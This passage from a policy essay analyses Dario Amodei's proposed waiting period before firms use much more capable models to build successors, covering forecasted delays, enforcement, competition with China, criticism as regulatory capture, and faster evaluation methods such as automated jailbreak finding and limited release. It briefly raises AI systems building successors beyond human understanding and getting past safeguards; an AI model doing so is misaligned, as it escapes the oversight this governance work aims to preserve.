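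Amodei also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen this period. He worries that models may soon be able to build their successors without human understanding.

If a company produces a new model every 120 days, a 60-day wait takes up half that time and a 90-day wait takes up three quarters. Research can continue during the wait because staff can keep using the previous model. With a 90-day wait, the newest model available for research would be between 90 and 210 days old, compared with 0 to 120 days without a wait. If new models came every 60 days, a company under a 90-day wait would always have at least one newer model that it couldn't yet use for research.

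Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland stresses that these numbers are very uncertain. The estimates are also based on a wait for every small improvement, whereas Amodei would require one only for models with significantly greater abilities. A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to require it.

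The waiting period removes one reason to cut tests short, since finishing in 20 days instead of 60 wouldn't save the company any research time. It doesn't require any testing, though. The company could still sell the model during the wait, so testers would still face pressure to finish before a launch. Amodei relies on his other rules to deal with that. A minimum wait can also turn into a deadline. If everyone expects to start using a model on day 61, testers who still have doubts on day 59 may feel much the same pressure as an FDA reviewer just before a goal date. The agency's power to extend the wait would help only if the agency used it fairly often.

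Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, about 12 percent of a 120-day cycle. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that safety and security work can use the new model from the start. That exception is sensible, but staff may struggle to apply it when the same research makes a model both safer and more capable. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, maintained throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

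Anthropic has also delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin reports that Amodei considers this a big delay, because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies. Lifland used a model to estimate that this will delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

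### Why a shared wait costs less

Suppose one company is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival. It would lose that lead if it waited 60 days alone, but keep it if the rival also had to wait 60 days. Both companies would still get the benefits of their new models later. In the earlier break-even example, a rival's coming launch tripled the daily cost of delay, and a wait that also held back the rival would remove much of that increase.

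This may be why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself while recommending 60 to 90 for everyone. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) treats the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competition with other companies. Amodei calls the 14-day period an experiment that may be extended. On the day his essay appeared, OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also argued for limits that all companies would share, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

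A shared waiting period works only if companies believe that their rivals are following it. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when its staff start using one for research. The waiting period would therefore be very hard to enforce without the evaluators inside each company.

An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese companies. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up much of that lead. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants tighter export controls to protect the lead. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, so he wants a pause now and a serious attempt at an international deal.

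David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, especially when they have a single family of models. He said the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models businesses are adopting.

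The point about fixed costs is sound. An audit that costs the same for everyone burdens a company with 50 employees much more than Anthropic, and Anthropic would benefit from having fewer competitors. But Amodei's rules would apply only at or near the frontier, which should exempt nearly all of the small models that Sacks has in mind. His objection is more serious for a start-up nearing the frontier that can't yet afford a permanent team of evaluators. Congress could pay for the evaluations with public funds or a levy based on revenue. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly ones that people can download and customise, and the exemption would leave many of these outside the rules.

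In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that a company should remain liable if it fails to take reasonable care, even if it follows the rules. Otherwise, a company that had waited the required 60 days would have little legal reason to run a test that needed 70.

For now, the waiting period is only a proposal. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September.

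### Saving time without cutting tests

Some designs could make a wait shorter or less burdensome without weakening the tests. Companies can start testing before training ends, much as rolling review starts the examination of a drug early. OpenAI already does this by testing saved copies of unfinished models. Amodei has proposed a legal duty to assess risks at the start of training, but this remains a proposal. Early assessment can also catch dangers that arise when staff use a model before its release.

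Some testing is also automated. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to give help that its safeguards should block. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outside testers combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with nearly five months of this outside testing. The result is promising because the company compared what the two methods found, not just their speed. But Anthropic judged the comparison itself, and the system covers only the filters against biological weapons, so it doesn't replace tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.

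With standing access, outside evaluators don't have to negotiate entry and learn a company's systems before every release. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November. Amodei's proposal would make this compulsory, modeled on the supervisors who work inside banks. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too friendly with the people they check. Anthropic's rules for the outside reviewers of its risk reports offer a partial remedy. Those reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company and shouldn't depend entirely on such companies for work.

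Reusing results can save more time than any of these measures, but it relies heavily on judgement. Anthropic can analyse similar models together in its risk reports if it justifies the grouping. Under its recommendations for the whole industry, one analysis might cover a broad category of models, with no new analysis for each release. Outside bodies would decide whether the argument was good enough, but that system doesn't exist yet.

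A company in a hurry risks treating a new model as more similar to an old one than it is. This judgment can be contentious, as in the dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. A company could reduce the risk by running a short, fixed set of tests on each new model and starting a full evaluation if any result differed much from the old model's.

Limited release gives a few users access while testing and other safety work continue. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

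On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restricted period gave defenders a head start and gave Anthropic experience of real use. It probably revealed less about misuse, because the selected organisations had strong reasons to behave well.

Limited release also can't contain a danger that arises inside the company before anyone outside has access, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face.
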